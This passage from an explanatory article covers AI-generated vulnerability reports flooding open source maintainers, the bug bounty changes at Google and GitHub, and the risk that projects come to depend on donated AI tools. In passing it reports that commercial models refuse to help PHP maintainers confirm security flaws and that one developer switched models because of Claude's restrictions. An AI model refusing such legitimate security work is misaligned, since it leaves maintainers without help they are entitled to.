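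Shorter deadlines are understandable, since attackers can now find the same flaws more quickly. Anthropic has also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, which would fit within a 30-day deadline. But that average can include only flaws already fixed, and maintainers had fixed just 12% of Anthropic's reports by November. The deadline may be realistic for well-staffed projects but much too short for those the grant is meant to help.

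A larger gap in both companies' policies is that they cover only flaws the company itself finds. They do not apply when a customer asks Claude or ChatGPT to search a project for flaws and sends the answer to its maintainers. Most of curl's reports come from first-time reporters, so the policies do not address the main source of the overload there.

The companies could limit this in their products. A chatbot could be built not to describe a suspected flaw as confirmed until it had run a test, or to read a project's security policy before drafting a report. Strict rules could get in the way of honest researchers, and of maintainers like those in PHP who already find that commercial models refuse to help them confirm a flaw. Determined senders could also switch to an open-weight model. But most slop seems to come from people making little effort, and even a small obstacle might put many of them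 off.

### How the donors protect themselves

The donors have been quicker to restrict the reports they receive. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, a guide for Google's Chrome staff, calls AI-generated reports "often nonsense" and lists ways to recognise them, such as references to unrelated CVEs. In 2026 Google also began asking Chrome's bug hunters for short reports with little more than a test that reproduces the flaw, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. It lowered some rewards but expected its total payments to rise.

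Google also changed its bounty program for open source software. CSO Online (2026) reported that the program would no longer accept AI-generated submissions, but the rule it quotes is narrower. Google now wants stronger evidence for certain tiers, such as a patch that the project has already accepted, and researchers can still use AI to find flaws.

GitHub made the clearest changes. In July 2026, its *Next chapter* (2026) announced that newcomers to the public bounty would be limited to four reports while they established a record of good work. GitHub also created a private programme for researchers with a record of valid findings, such as one critical flaw or seven low-severity ones. The private programme pays at least $30,000 for a critical vulnerability, while the public bounty pays $10,000 for a critical vulnerability and $250 for a low-severity one. This should discourage people from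 sending many trivial reports in the hope that one will pay.

Open source maintainers who use GitHub's private inbox would like similar protection. GitHub told them it was considering limits on how many reports people can send, checks before submission and required fields. It was also exploring an AI assistant that could warn a maintainer when a report mentions a function that isn't in the code. GitHub later said it had made a couple of improvements and was still working on better support for triage.

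In their replies, maintainers described some basic problems. One with 70 code repositories had to open 70 pages to check for reports. Another could not search existing reports for duplicates. Several wanted their automated tests to run on private fixes, but GitHub would not promise a date for this because a test system could leak details of the flaw.

The difference has reasonable explanations. GitHub's own bounty runs on HackerOne, which already offered a way to limit newcomers, while the private inbox serves a vast number of projects with different needs. A limit that suits curl might prevent a small project from hearing about a serious flaw. Still, GitHub is a donor that also runs the inbox, and it could help many maintainers by improving that product, without giving anyone a grant. The charge that the donors do too little at the source is stronger than the charge that they gave too little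 money.

### Whether maintainers will become dependent

Some of the help could benefit the donors later. GitHub says that more than 280,000 maintainers are eligible for free access to its AI coding assistant, Copilot Pro, and other services. Projects in GitHub's security fund receive $10,000 in cash and $100,000 in Microsoft cloud credits. ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source 'AI slop' reports* lists Big Sleep, CodeMender and Sec-Gemini among the tools and research that Google plans to extend to open source projects.

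The risk is lock-in, where switching suppliers becomes so expensive or inconvenient that a customer stays even if the price rises or the service gets worse. A project might build its triage around a free model, lose the free access, and then have to pay or do the work by hand. FreeBSD's engineers, for instance, have free access to AI models only while their project lasts.

Scrutineer, the scanner that several of the funded teams use, is open source, so anyone can keep using and changing it after the grant ends. But it runs on Anthropic's Claude, which is not open source. The instructions for each check are ordinary text, and another model could probably follow many of them, though someone would have to test whether the results were as good.

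Other tools from the programme carry less risk of dependence on the donors. Drupal's search rules for Opengrep don't need a language model at all, and its mailbox tool uses open-weight models. Kroah-Hartman hopes for bug-fixing tools that developers run locally, which would also reduce dependence. Anil Madhavapeddy switched from Claude to a Chinese model as soon as Claude's restrictions got in his way, which suggests that individual users are not yet very locked in. An organisation with automated systems built around one model would find switching harder.

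Dependence on short-term salaries is a more immediate problem, because even the renewed contracts end around spring 2027. If a team leaves then, its tools and written methods will remain, but maintainers will lose the people who check reports for them.

Longer grants would help, though some maintainers doubt that corporate money is the answer. Depierre (2026) complained in *The Hobbyist Maintainer Economic Gravity Well* that people demand payment from large companies without asking whether it would help maintainers who write software as a hobby. Someone with a full-time job can't easily use a few thousand dollars to free up their evenings. Maintainers of small projects had told Alpha-Omega something similar in 2024.

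Companies could instead lend people. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) suggests that they give expert employees more time to scan, triage and fix open source software, or pay for professional triage services. This would directly help with the shortage of skilled labour, and employees who already maintain a project could also approve and release fixes. But an employer can call its staff back at any time. Akrites asks its members for engineers on a similar basis, and some maintainers already worry about how much influence this gives those members.
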